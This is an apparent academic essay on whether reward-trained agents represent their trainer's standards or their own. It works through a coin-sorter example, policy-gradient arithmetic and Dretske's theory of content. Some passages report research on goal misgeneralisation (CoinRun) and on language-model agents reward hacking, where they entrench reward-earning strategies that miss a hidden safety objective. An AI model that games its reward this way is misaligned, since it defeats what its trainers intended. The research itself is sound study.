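# Whether agents trained by reward acquire representations of their own or only their trainer's standards

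## What does it mean to ask whose representations a trained agent has?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from reward, a number it receives after it acts. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely and those that led to low reward less likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs to play Atari games, with the game score as the reward, and to adjust language models, with people's judgements of the models' answers as the reward. Researchers call the learning system an agent, without implying that it has a mind.

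Someone other than the agent decides what earns reward, such as a game designer who sets the scoring or a rater who prefers one answer to another. Training on that reward produces internal states in the agent that respond to some things and not to others, and that steer its behaviour. Researchers readily call such states representations, for example of a ball on the screen or of whether a statement is true. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over what it takes for a physical state to be about anything, and an agent that gets its criterion of success from someone else is an awkward case for them. Its states may be about balls and truth, or they may only reflect what the trainer approves of. People who ask whether the representations are the agent's own or its trainer's are usually asking more than one question.

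### Learning from reward

An agent receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a reward and a new observation. Its policy is the learned mapping from observations to actions. Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* (2018), the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, compares a policy to the stimulus–response rules of psychology, though a policy may also involve a long computation and may give only the probability of each action. An internal state usually links observation to action. In the general scheme of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the methods, the agent updates this state with each observation and uses it to choose an action. If the agent has representations, this state is where to look for them.

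Supervised learning works from labelled answers. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares two well-known systems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, receives a picture and assigns probabilities to 1,000 categories. The training procedure then adjusts the network towards the correct label. DQN, which reached human-level scores on Atari games in 2015, receives the pixels on the screen and the change in the score. This feedback doesn't specify which joystick move would have been best. A move that earns no points now may be the only way to reach a position that earns many later, so the learning method has to credit the earlier moves that led to a reward. Unlike AlexNet's answers, DQN's moves also affect what it observes next.

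Rewards can also be poor evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, lists rewards that are delayed, sparse, noisy or incomplete. A trainer who labels examples gives the agent the answers, but one who uses rewards scores its attempts, so whatever standard she has in mind reaches the agent only as a series of numbers.

### A coin sorter

Suppose a machine in England sorts coins. Each coin rolls past two sensors, which read its weight and the design stamped on it. These two readings are the machine's observation. A small neural network turns them into an internal state, which leads to an action, either accept or reject. An operator supplies the reward: +1 when the machine accepts a coin that she takes to be legal tender, −1 when it accepts anything else, and 0 when it rejects. Without the penalty, the machine could earn the maximum reward by accepting every coin. After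 thousands of coins, it accepts most of the good ones and rejects most of the bad.

The operator is competent but makes mistakes. Most are random, but she accepts one type of well-made forgery every time. Her standard, the criterion she means to reward, is that a coin is legal tender. Her verdict is the judgement she actually makes of a coin, mistakes included, and this verdict determines the reward.

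The sorter adapts an example from Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), which describes a "two-bitser", the part of an American soft-drink machine that tests for US quarters. Genuine quarters and good slugs put it into the same physical state. Dennett then imagined the device in Panama, where standard vending machines could not distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, which American mints had made from the same metal stock. There it works as a detector of quarter-balboas, and a US quarter now counts as a slug, although nothing inside the device has changed. The only change to Dennett's example that matters is that the sorter had to learn its job, whereas engineers built the two-bitser to do its job.

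According to the Bank of England's *What is legal tender?*, a shop may refuse any coin it likes; the law only prevents a creditor from suing a debtor who has offered full payment in legal tender. What counts as legal tender depends on the place, the date and even the sum, since pennies and twopences are legal tender only up to 20p. Bulgarians could pay in lev or euro until the end of January 2026, according to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Since 1 February, the euro has been the only legal tender (Bulgarian National Bank, 2026), although the weight and stamp of the lev coins did not change.

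Legal tender is in this respect a convention, a rule that holds because a group follows it and that could have been different. Driving on the right and money are common examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Aristotle as saying that money exists by law and that people can make it useless. A statute defines legal tender, but it could have named other coins. So the operator is teaching the sorter to respect a distinction that may not correspond to any physical difference between the coins.

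### Carrying information and being wrong

Machine-learning engineers use "representation" for almost any internal encoding of data. Landau and Keren (2026) grant in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that this loose usage serves engineering well, but it leaves open what, if anything, an encoding is about. Asking whose representations an agent has requires a stricter sense, in which a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can do so incorrectly. Its content is whatever must be true for the state to be correct.

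Carrying information requires much less than representing. A state carries information about a feature of the world when it depends statistically on that feature, or the feature on it. By that measure, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a heart rate represents excitement, and causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. Information also fails to account for error. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prismatic glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches left for things on her right. A natural explanation is that her visual system misrepresents where they are. Yet her visual states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so a measure of information does not detect the error.

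Defining content by causes runs into the same trouble. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Joan sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. If the content of her belief were whatever causes beliefs of that type, it would include small foxes, so her belief would mean "a cat or a small fox" and would be true. On this view, anything that seemed to be a mistake would widen the content and so count as correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it also arises for the sorter. Its "accept" state comes on for both pound coins and good forgeries, and it carries excellent information about the presence of one or the other.

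Many proposals therefore add use as a criterion. Baker and colleagues distinguish information in a format that other parts of a system could read from information that those parts actually use. Signals leaving the retina, for instance, contain information about an object's identity, but the brain has to process them further before that information is easy to read. By contrast, a network might hold readable information about a coin's weight that never affects whether it accepts the coin. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies three criteria (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) to an imagined neural network that follows the right procedure for judging sameness almost perfectly. According to the paper, when the network wrongly treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to call its internal state a misrepresentation, and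 this may even help to explain the wrong answer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the possibility of error out of its criteria for recognising a representation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. But we need that criterion when asking whose standard an agent follows, because a state that cannot be wrong is not subject to any standard, whether the agent's own or anyone else's. Omitting it may be reasonable when searching a network for representations.

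### Source, target and aim

Even if the sorter's "accept" state represents something, asking whether that representation belongs to the sorter or to the operator could mean three different things.

The source question is where the state's content comes from. Dennett held that the vending machine is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-slugs, only because of the shared intentions of its designers, builders, owners and users. Philosophers call such content derived, and they call content original if a state has it without anyone's interpretation. The sorter is a less clear case because its operator chose what to reward but not what the internal state should respond to, and she may not know that the state exists. Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, held that learning can give a state content of its own by putting it in control of behaviour because of what it indicates. Whether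 this applies to a sorter trained by an operator is disputed.

The target question is what the state stands for. It might stand for legal tender, for a certain weight and stamp, or for the operator's approval. These nearly always go together during training, so the way to separate them is to ask when the state would be mistaken. Suppose the sorter learned in 2016 on the round £1 coin, which was often forged and which, according to The Royal Mint, lost its legal tender status on 15 October 2017. Suppose also that the operator learns of this change. The table lists four coins that might trigger the "accept" state and shows whether the state would be correct under each reading.

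| Coin | Stands for legal tender | Stands for weight and stamp | Stands for the operator's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round £1 coin in 2016 | correct | correct | correct |
| Forgery that the operator always passes | mistaken | correct | correct |
| Round £1 coin in 2016 that she refuses by a slip | correct | correct | mistaken |
| Round £1 coin in 2018 | mistaken | correct | mistaken |

Part of this difficulty is old. Landau and Keren describe a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog. The dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all lie on the causal path to that state, so causation alone does not determine which one the state represents. Like the reflected light, a coin's weight and stamp lie on the path between the coin and the sorter's state. The operator's approval is a stranger candidate for what the state represents, because it is not on that path. It comes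 after the sorter has acted, through the reward, and is a candidate only because the sorter was trained.

The aim question is whether accepting legal tender is one of the sorter's aims or merely something it does. Sutton and Barto's definition of the learning problem does not settle what aim, if any, a trained system has. They write that the agent's "sole objective" is to maximise its total reward, but they carefully distinguish the learning problem from the methods for solving it. Butlin distinguishes having a goal from having a function. A heart has a function, which it can perform well or badly, but no goals. On Butlin's account, a system has goals only if it learned by a process that is sensitive to how the system's outputs affect its later inputs and that works to increase reward over a whole episode. DQN meets these conditions, but AlexNet does not.

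The sorter seems to fail it as well. What it does with one coin does not affect the next, so its task is close to what researchers call a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and its choices do not change the situation it faces. Butlin does not generally count systems that solve such problems as agents. A sorter whose choices affected later coins, perhaps because customers stopped bringing the kinds it rejected, would be a better candidate. Even then, it would be an open question whether its aim was legal tender, the operator's approval or the reward itself.

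Where a representation's content comes from, what it is about, and what the agent cares about can vary independently. If engineers hand-wire a coin sorter with fixed weight limits and a stored picture of the stamp, and its owners use it to detect legal tender, then its state represents legal tender and is wrong when it accepts a forgery. That content is derived, and nobody would be tempted to credit the machine with an aim. Now suppose another sorter learned under an operator who favored shiny coins, and that learning gave its state original content. That content might still be that the operator will approve. The representation would originate in the sorter but be about its trainer, so one could defend calling it either the sorter's own or its trainer's. Few people doubt that a human cashier's thoughts have content of their own, or that some of them are about legal tender, yet he may check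 the coins only to keep his job.

The source, target and aim questions all depend on what training has built, so how reward changes a network is relevant to each. The source question depends on whether learning from reward can give a state meaning without an interpreter, whether it matters that a trainer designed the learner and chose the reward, and whether a reward set by others can lead to concepts that none of them supplied. Conventions are relevant mainly to the target question, as are experiments that separate fact from verdict in trained models. Language models that learn from approval raise the source and target questions together, because their words already had meanings among the people who wrote the training text. Evidence on the aim question has to come from what an agent does when keeping to the standard is no longer rewarded.

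## How does reward change what a network represents?

A reward is a single number. A large network has billions of parameters (also called weights), which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training has to use the reward to adjust all of these parameters, and the rule for doing so limits how much of a trainer's standard the network can acquire.

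### The update rule

Many training methods are versions of the policy gradient. After the agent has acted and received a reward, the training procedure changes every parameter by

Δθ = α × A × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ

Here θ is a parameter and Δθ is the change to it. The term π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to action a, which the agent took in state s. The derivative ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ measures how much a small increase in θ would have raised the logarithm of that probability. The advantage A is the reward the agent received minus its average reward in that state. The step size α is a small positive number that keeps any one experience from changing the network much.

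Reward enters this formula only through A, which multiplies everything else. The derivative determines which parameters change and in what proportion, and it depends on the current network, the observation and the action. So the coin sorter's operator can make a change larger or smaller, or reverse it, but she can't indicate what made a coin good.

The simplest possible sorter multiplies the weight reading by one parameter and the stamp reading by another, and adds the results. The sum, z, is the sorter's internal state, and the sorter accepts the coin with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). After an acceptance, the derivative of log p with respect to each parameter is (1 − p) times the corresponding reading. In this example, the weight reading is 2 and the stamp reading is 1 on every genuine coin, and both are 0 on everything else. Both parameters start at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The step size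 is 0.1.

The first coin is genuine, the sorter happens to accept it, and the operator gives a reward of +1. If half the objects are genuine, accepting at random earns 0 on average, so the advantage is 1. The parameters change as follows:

- for the weight reading, 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1
- for the stamp reading, 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05

On the next genuine coin, weight contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the sum and the stamp contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the acceptance probability rises to 56.2%. It is 55.0% for a blank slug of the right weight and 51.2% for a correctly stamped disc of the wrong weight. Weight contributes four times as much as the stamp, although its reading is only twice as large, because the larger reading makes its parameter grow faster and is then multiplied by that parameter.

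The sorter gets its reward at once. Where rewards come later, many systems credit the earlier actions by means of the temporal-difference error:

δ = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the system's current estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. R is the reward it then receives, s′ is the state it reaches, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error δ is the difference between a new estimate, made one step later using the reward just received, and the old one.

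Butlin explains how this passes credit back to earlier moves. Suppose an agent needs two moves to earn a reward of 10, all estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The first time the agent succeeds, the error for the last move is 10, so the estimate for that move rises to 1. On the next attempt, the first move earns no reward itself, but it leads to a state where the next move has an estimate of 1. The error for the first move is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and its estimate rises to 0.09. With repetition, an agent can learn to prefer a move that brings less immediate reward because of what it leads to.

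In DQN, which plays Atari games, a network computes Q, and training changes each parameter in proportion to the temporal-difference error δ times the derivative of Q with respect to that parameter. Reward is one term in δ. Actor-critic systems combine value learning with policy gradients. A "critic" estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and its temporal-difference errors serve as the advantages for training the "actor", which is the policy.

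A network with several layers can develop features it didn't have at the start, because the same rule also adjusts the parameters that produce the intermediate features. Long training can build detectors that nobody designed, such as the chess concepts that researchers found in the game-playing program AlphaZero. Each training step still starts from what the network already computes.

### Features that always occur together

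The operator now trains the sorter on thousands of objects, with a constant added to the sum so that it can learn to reject. Training can adjust this constant too. Every update on a genuine coin still changes the weight and stamp parameters in the ratio 2 to 1, and updates on worthless objects change neither, since their readings are 0. When the sorter accepts 99% of genuine coins and 1% of worthless objects, it will also accept 94% of blank slugs of the right weight and 6% of stamped discs of the wrong weight, although the operator has never rewarded or penalised it for either.

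A different starting point gives a different sorter. If the stamp parameter starts at 6 instead of 0, the trained sorter has the same 99% and 1% acceptance rates on the training objects, but it accepts only 11% of the slugs and 89% of the stamped discs. Recalibrating the sensors so that a genuine coin reads 1 for weight and 2 for stamp swaps the original sorter's rates for slugs and stamped discs. All three sorters earn the same reward in training. The rule is therefore underdetermined by the rewards, which fit several rules equally well, and the network's starting state and the strength of its features determine which one it learns.

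*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version. Suppose that two objectives call for the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour in some other situation. If we know only that the training process returns some capable agent that does as well as possible in training, that agent may pursue the wrong objective. The lemma shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on the learner.

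The operator needs an object that has one feature without the other. Suppose that, after its first update, the sorter accepts a slug and she gives it a reward of −1. The parameter for weight changes by 0.1 × (−1) × 0.45 × 2 = −0.09, and the parameter for the stamp doesn't change. Weight now contributes 0.02 to the decision on a genuine coin, less than the stamp's 0.05, so one slug has nearly undone the sorter's reliance on weight. But this correction depends on the operator coming across the slug and recognising it. The forgery that she always passes produces no such correction, and it leaves open whether the sorter has learned which coins are genuine or which coins she accepts.

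The same arithmetic predicts much of what larger agents do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. Although training had never involved such a choice, a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach first more often in about 90% of pairs not used to compute the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which fits the known biases of this type of network.

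Brown and Young then simulated the training with a model that has ten adjustable values, one for each colour and shape, instead of the agents' 4.8 million parameters. Each step moves the values in a direction that depends only on the goal's features and on how salient each feature is to the network. This update has the same form as the sorter's, with salience in place of the readings of 2 and 1. Although the model was fitted only to agents trained on one object, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

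Brown and Young also found that what an agent learned first persisted and could block later learning. When the second object shared a feature with the first, the agent came to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, if the sorter has already learned to accept 99% of coins by weight alone, 1 − p is 0.01 rather than 0.5, so a reward of the same size moves the stamp parameter a fiftieth as much. However, Brown and Young used only one type of network in one type of maze, and a version of their model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the variation.

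Chance also affects what a network learns to represent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simple maze, some of them to reach a yellow line. The agents received separate red, green and blue values, with yellow represented as a mix of red and green. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many of these agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Someone who saw only the first group might conclude that they had learned shape. The researchers propose that those agents had learned to detect the yellow line mainly by its green component, and the others by its red. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets both the network's initial parameters and the mazes it trains on. The explanation is incomplete, since an agent's preference between a green line and a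 red one accounted for only about half of the variation in its choices between a red line and a yellow gem.

### CoinRun and its successors

The best-known demonstration of underdetermination uses a platform game called CoinRun. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in a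 new situation but pursues something other than what its trainer rewarded.

"Go right" and "go to the wall" would both explain this behaviour, so the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic, however, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and over 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The actor and the critic shared most of their network and learned from the same rewards, but they learned different substitutes for the coin. There may therefore be no single answer to what an agent's states stand for.

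The success rate of such an agent can be misleading, because a player who runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a program that only made random rightward moves and jumps. They then tried a proprietary method that compares unrewarded footage of the new levels with the old ones and produces two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.4% of levels. When a person picked the right candidate, supplying information that the training rewards had left out, the figure rose to 71.7%.

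More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, it was enough to spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that a small share of varied levels is not always enough. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of training levels. A second game needed a similar share, and a third only about 1%.

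Their explanation is that when informative levels are rare, an agent that fails all of them loses very little reward on average, so training that finds only approximately the best policy may stop there. They therefore tried methods that repeatedly train the agent on the levels where its score falls furthest below the best possible score. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels were informative. The strongest version worked in all three games even at 0.001%, but it needed an exact calculation of the best possible score in each level, which is rarely available. With estimated scores, one of the methods did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The approach also assumes that the reward is reliable in unusual levels, where a trainer is most likely to misjudge it.

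CoinRun remains the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses it to explain how a model can learn the wrong lesson from its training. The example is discouraging for the coin sorter, because the mint gives real coins both the right weight and the right stamp, and only forgers and careless machinists produce exceptions.

### What reward changes in a pretrained language model

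The sorter and the CoinRun agent start as untrained networks and learn from reward. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a large body of human writing, so it already has features for arithmetic, politeness and many other things when training by reward begins. The sorter example suggests that reward would mostly favour features that are already strong.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports experiments with text versions of small grid puzzles in which the reward given to the model does not fully capture a hidden safety objective. The models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, could already find a strategy that earned some reward when training began. Reinforcement learning then entrenched that strategy before the models had tried the safe one. Prompts to explore and a bonus for varied behaviour did not solve the problem. A policy-gradient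 method can only reinforce actions the agent takes, so a better action it never tries has no effect on training.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) fed the written reasoning of trained models, piece by piece, to the original model and measured how often the original would have chosen the same next piece. The original's choices differed much less often from those of models trained by reinforcement learning than from those of models trained to imitate worked answers. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared internal features. Models fine-tuned on worked answers had acquired many features that the original lacked, while models trained with reward had acquired few and kept most of the original structure. The paper's explanation is that reward, unlike imitation, doesn't force a model to adopt any particular style of reasoning.

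In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence. They followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters through training on mathematics problems, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into separate features, many of which people can interpret. They fitted one set of features to the original model and all its later versions so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially, most of them near the output. Features that responded to arithmetic operators, line breaks between steps and the marks around formulas grew stronger, while features that responded to the things and units in the problems grew weaker.

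Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features directly to the activity of the original model, without any training. The share of problems with the correct answer in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Overall, they estimate that this method recovers about 80% of the gain. When they ignored the format and counted only correct answers, the difference was much smaller. So the reward had mostly taught this model to present answers in a form the grader could read.

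In another test, they took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and let the original model try each one 64 times. It solved all 29 at least once, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, which is too often for guesswork. The model could already find these solutions, but not reliably. Du and colleagues also cite work in which even spurious rewards made a model more accurate, apparently by bringing out habits from pretraining. It's hard to see how such a reward could have taught the model any mathematics.

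There is also evidence that reward does more than select. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and they cite other researchers who found that prolonged training extends what a model can solve. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) report that after a model was trained on rewards for its own fresh outputs, more of its internal pathways were strongly active and their activity was more varied. Training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers had a weaker and less consistent effect. These findings are compatible with the others, since a network can use its old features more intensely and in new combinations.

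Short runs of reinforcement learning seem mainly to select among representations that a language model already has, and longer training may add new ones. The studies of individual features used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody knows how far their findings apply to the much larger systems now in use. If they do apply, the trainer's reward affects which features control a language model's answers more than it affects what the features respond to.

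### What a reward function can express

An operator can't always express her standard as rewards, even if she makes no mistakes, though the discussion of the sorter assumed she could. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The usual kind, a Markov reward function, bases that number only on the present step, not on what happened before it. According to the reward hypothesis, a well-known conjecture, all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of such numbers.

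In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this idea by imagining a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards. One way to define a task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one; a stricter version also requires the acceptable ones to earn the same. Abel and colleagues proved that for some environments and sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward function can express the task.

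An example with two states shows why. Suppose that £1 coins come in an old and a new design, in equal numbers. These are the two states, and the operator cares only that the sorter takes the same action in both, whether that is accepting or rejecting the coin. Let a and b be the rewards for accepting the old and the new design, and c and d the rewards for rejecting them.

| Policy | Reward for one coin of each design | Acceptable? |
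|---|---|---|
| Accept both | a + b | yes |
| Reject both | c + d | yes |
| Accept only the old design | a + d | no |
| Accept only the new design | c + b | no |

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers she chooses. Abel and colleagues' two-state example requires a different action in each state, but swapping the names of the actions in one state turns it into this one. They also mention the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for the stricter version: a set of policies can be the optimal set for some reward function only if one can specify it by listing the permitted actions separately for each state. A requirement to take the same action in both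 states cannot be specified that way, because the action permitted in one state depends on the action chosen in the other. Many conventions have a similar form. For example, it matters less which side of the road people drive on than that they all choose the same one.

The operator can work around this in practice. She could reward the sorter for accepting both designs, and it would then behave acceptably, although her rewards would not convey that rejecting both was just as good. She could let the state include what the sorter did with the last coin of the other design and reward it for doing the same again. Or she could use several reward numbers at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that this is enough to characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. She can therefore still train an acceptable sorter, but the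 theorem means she can't treat an ordinary reward function as a full statement of what she wants. The problem also occurs outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified the exact conditions under which Markov rewards can express a preference. They start from preferences between possible histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and allow the discount to vary from step to step. Such a preference must satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, plus one they call temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the preference between them but may not reverse it. The operator's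 wish for equal treatment breaks this rule because she prefers the sorter to accept the new design if it has accepted the old one, and to reject the new design if it has rejected the old one.

A reward function can also contain more than the standard it expresses. Multiplying all the operator's rewards by ten would not change which policies are better than others. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that rewards are like the syntax of a language, in that they are forms that combine according to rules and a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. On their view, the meaning of a reward function is a ranking of policies, and two quite different reward functions can mean the same thing. They present the 2021 theorem as a limit on what this language can express, but they overstate it slightly when they say informally that every finite environment has a set of acceptable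 policies that rewards cannot express. The original proof shows only that some environments do. With one state and two actions, for example, rewards can express every possible set.

In Abel and Ho's account, rewards have a meaning, but the ranking they express is the operator's. Bowling and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's own goals from the goals its designer has for it. The update rule doesn't pass the operator's ranking on to the sorter. The sorter receives one number for each coin, and that number is always 0 when it rejects the coin, so it receives no information about the operator's opinion of the coins it rejects.

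## Does learning from reward give an internal state a meaning of its own?

Fred Dretske's argument that learning can create original content comes from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which asks how reasons can matter in a world of physical causes. Suppose a man walks to the kitchen because he believes there is beer in the fridge. His legs move because nerve impulses make his muscles contract, so a complete account of the nerves seems to leave the belief nothing to explain. Dretske thought the belief still explains why the man's nerves are connected as they are.

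### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske treated behaviour as a process in which an internal state causes a movement, so if an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the movement isn't the rat's behaviour. He distinguished the triggering cause of this process, which sets it off, from its structuring cause, which explains why the internal state produces that movement rather than another.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the difference between triggering and structuring causes with a thermostat that opens a garage door on warm days. Heat bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. That explains why the door opened this afternoon, but not why the thermostat is connected to the door rather than to the furnace. The owner may have wired it that way to let the dog out in warm weather, or as a joke. Dretske's example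 in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

Butlin illustrates the same idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Even before it learns, its visual system enters a particular state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores and finds the pellets palatable, so a connection forms between that state and pecking. When the bird pecks later, the triggering cause is the pellet in front of it, which acts through light, eye and nerves. The structuring cause is that pecking in that state brought food in the past, because the state occurred when red pellets were there. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in it would have brought food no more often than pecking at other times, and no special connection would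 have formed.

### Recruitment

Dretske's name for this kind of learning is recruitment. His argument that it creates meaning runs as follows:

1. An internal state indicates a feature of the environment, which means roughly that the state occurs when the feature is present.
2. A certain movement brings reward when the feature is present.
3. Learning strengthens the connection between the state and the movement, and it does so because the state indicates the feature.
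4. A state that controls a movement for that reason has the function of indicating the feature.
5. Things can fail to perform their functions, so the state now represents the feature, and misrepresents when it occurs without it.

An engineer who builds a thermostat also uses a metal strip because it indicates the temperature, and so gives the strip the function of indicating it. But that function depends on what the engineer believed and wanted. The bird's internal state gets its function through rewards, and nobody has to know that the state exists, so Dretske could regard its content as original. He thought the state acquired "a genuine meaning" once what it indicated helped to explain the animal's behaviour, and that it was then a simple kind of belief.

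Dretske treated desire in a similar way, as Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*. An animal desires something if getting it tends to strengthen connections of this kind. By that standard, the coin sorter together with its training procedure desires a reward of +1, which is hard to believe of a machine with three adjustable numbers. His account of belief is more plausible, and most of the debate has been about that.

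### Does reward strengthen a state because of what it indicates?

Simple arithmetic shows that learning strengthens a connection in the sorter because of what the state indicates. Suppose the sorter has a third sensor, which reads 1 for shiny objects and 0 for dull ones, and that half the genuine coins and half the worthless objects are shiny. At the start of training, the sorter accepts at random. Each time it accepts a shiny genuine coin, the shininess parameter rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. Each time it accepts a shiny worthless object, the parameter falls by 0.05. On average these changes cancel out. But the weight parameter rises whenever the sorter accepts a genuine coin, though by less and less as acceptance becomes more likely. It never falls, because worthless objects give a weight reading of 0. The rewards therefore connect weight rather than shininess to acceptance, because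 weight is correlated with being a genuine coin.

Dretske's picture fits the sorter less well in another respect. He described a state that already indicates something and gains control of behavior through learning, as when a bird that can detect red pellets learns to eat them. The sorter's weight reading also indicates something before training, but its internal state, the sum z, does not, because all the parameters start at 0 and z is therefore 0 for every coin. But z controls acceptance from the beginning, since the acceptance probability is a fixed function of z, and training later gives it something to indicate. In a network with several layers, an intermediate feature can acquire something to indicate and gain control of behavior at the same time, because training adjusts both the parameters that produce the feature and those that carry its effects.

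I think the argument still works if we loosen it a little. For Dretske, the state's correlation with the feature must help explain why the state now controls the behaviour. Training can meet that condition by building the correlation and then preserving it because acting on it brings reward. Pretrained language models are closer to his original account, because short runs of reward training seem mainly to change which of their existing internal features control the answers.

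Lockery and Stich asked whether brains also work this way. In 1989, neurobiologists knew little about operant conditioning, in which reward depends on what the animal does, so Lockery and Stich turned to classical conditioning, in which a stimulus predicts an event whatever the animal does. Their main example was *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. A shock to the tail makes it pull the gill in more strongly. After experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock, that neuron produced a stronger gill response, but an unpaired sensory neuron did not. The change was at the connection between the sensory and motor neurons.

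That is the selectivity Dretske's account requires. Training only strengthened a connection that already existed, but Lockery and Stich argue that this makes no difference as long as what the neuron indicates helps explain why its connection was the one that changed. The experiments support the idea that nervous systems strengthen indicators selectively, but they are only indirect evidence about learning from reward, because the slug got the shock whether or not it moved its gill.

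### When is the state wrong?

The step from indicating to representing is harder to defend, because indication, at least as Dretske first defined it, leaves no room for error. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) holds that a signal carries the information that something is the case only if the probability that it is the case, given the signal, is 1. One reason for this strict definition is that information could otherwise be lost as one signal copied another. If one signal made a fact 91% probable, and a second signal made the first 91% probable, the second might make the fact only about 83% probable. Another reason is that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know that a ball drawn from it is red just because the odds are good.

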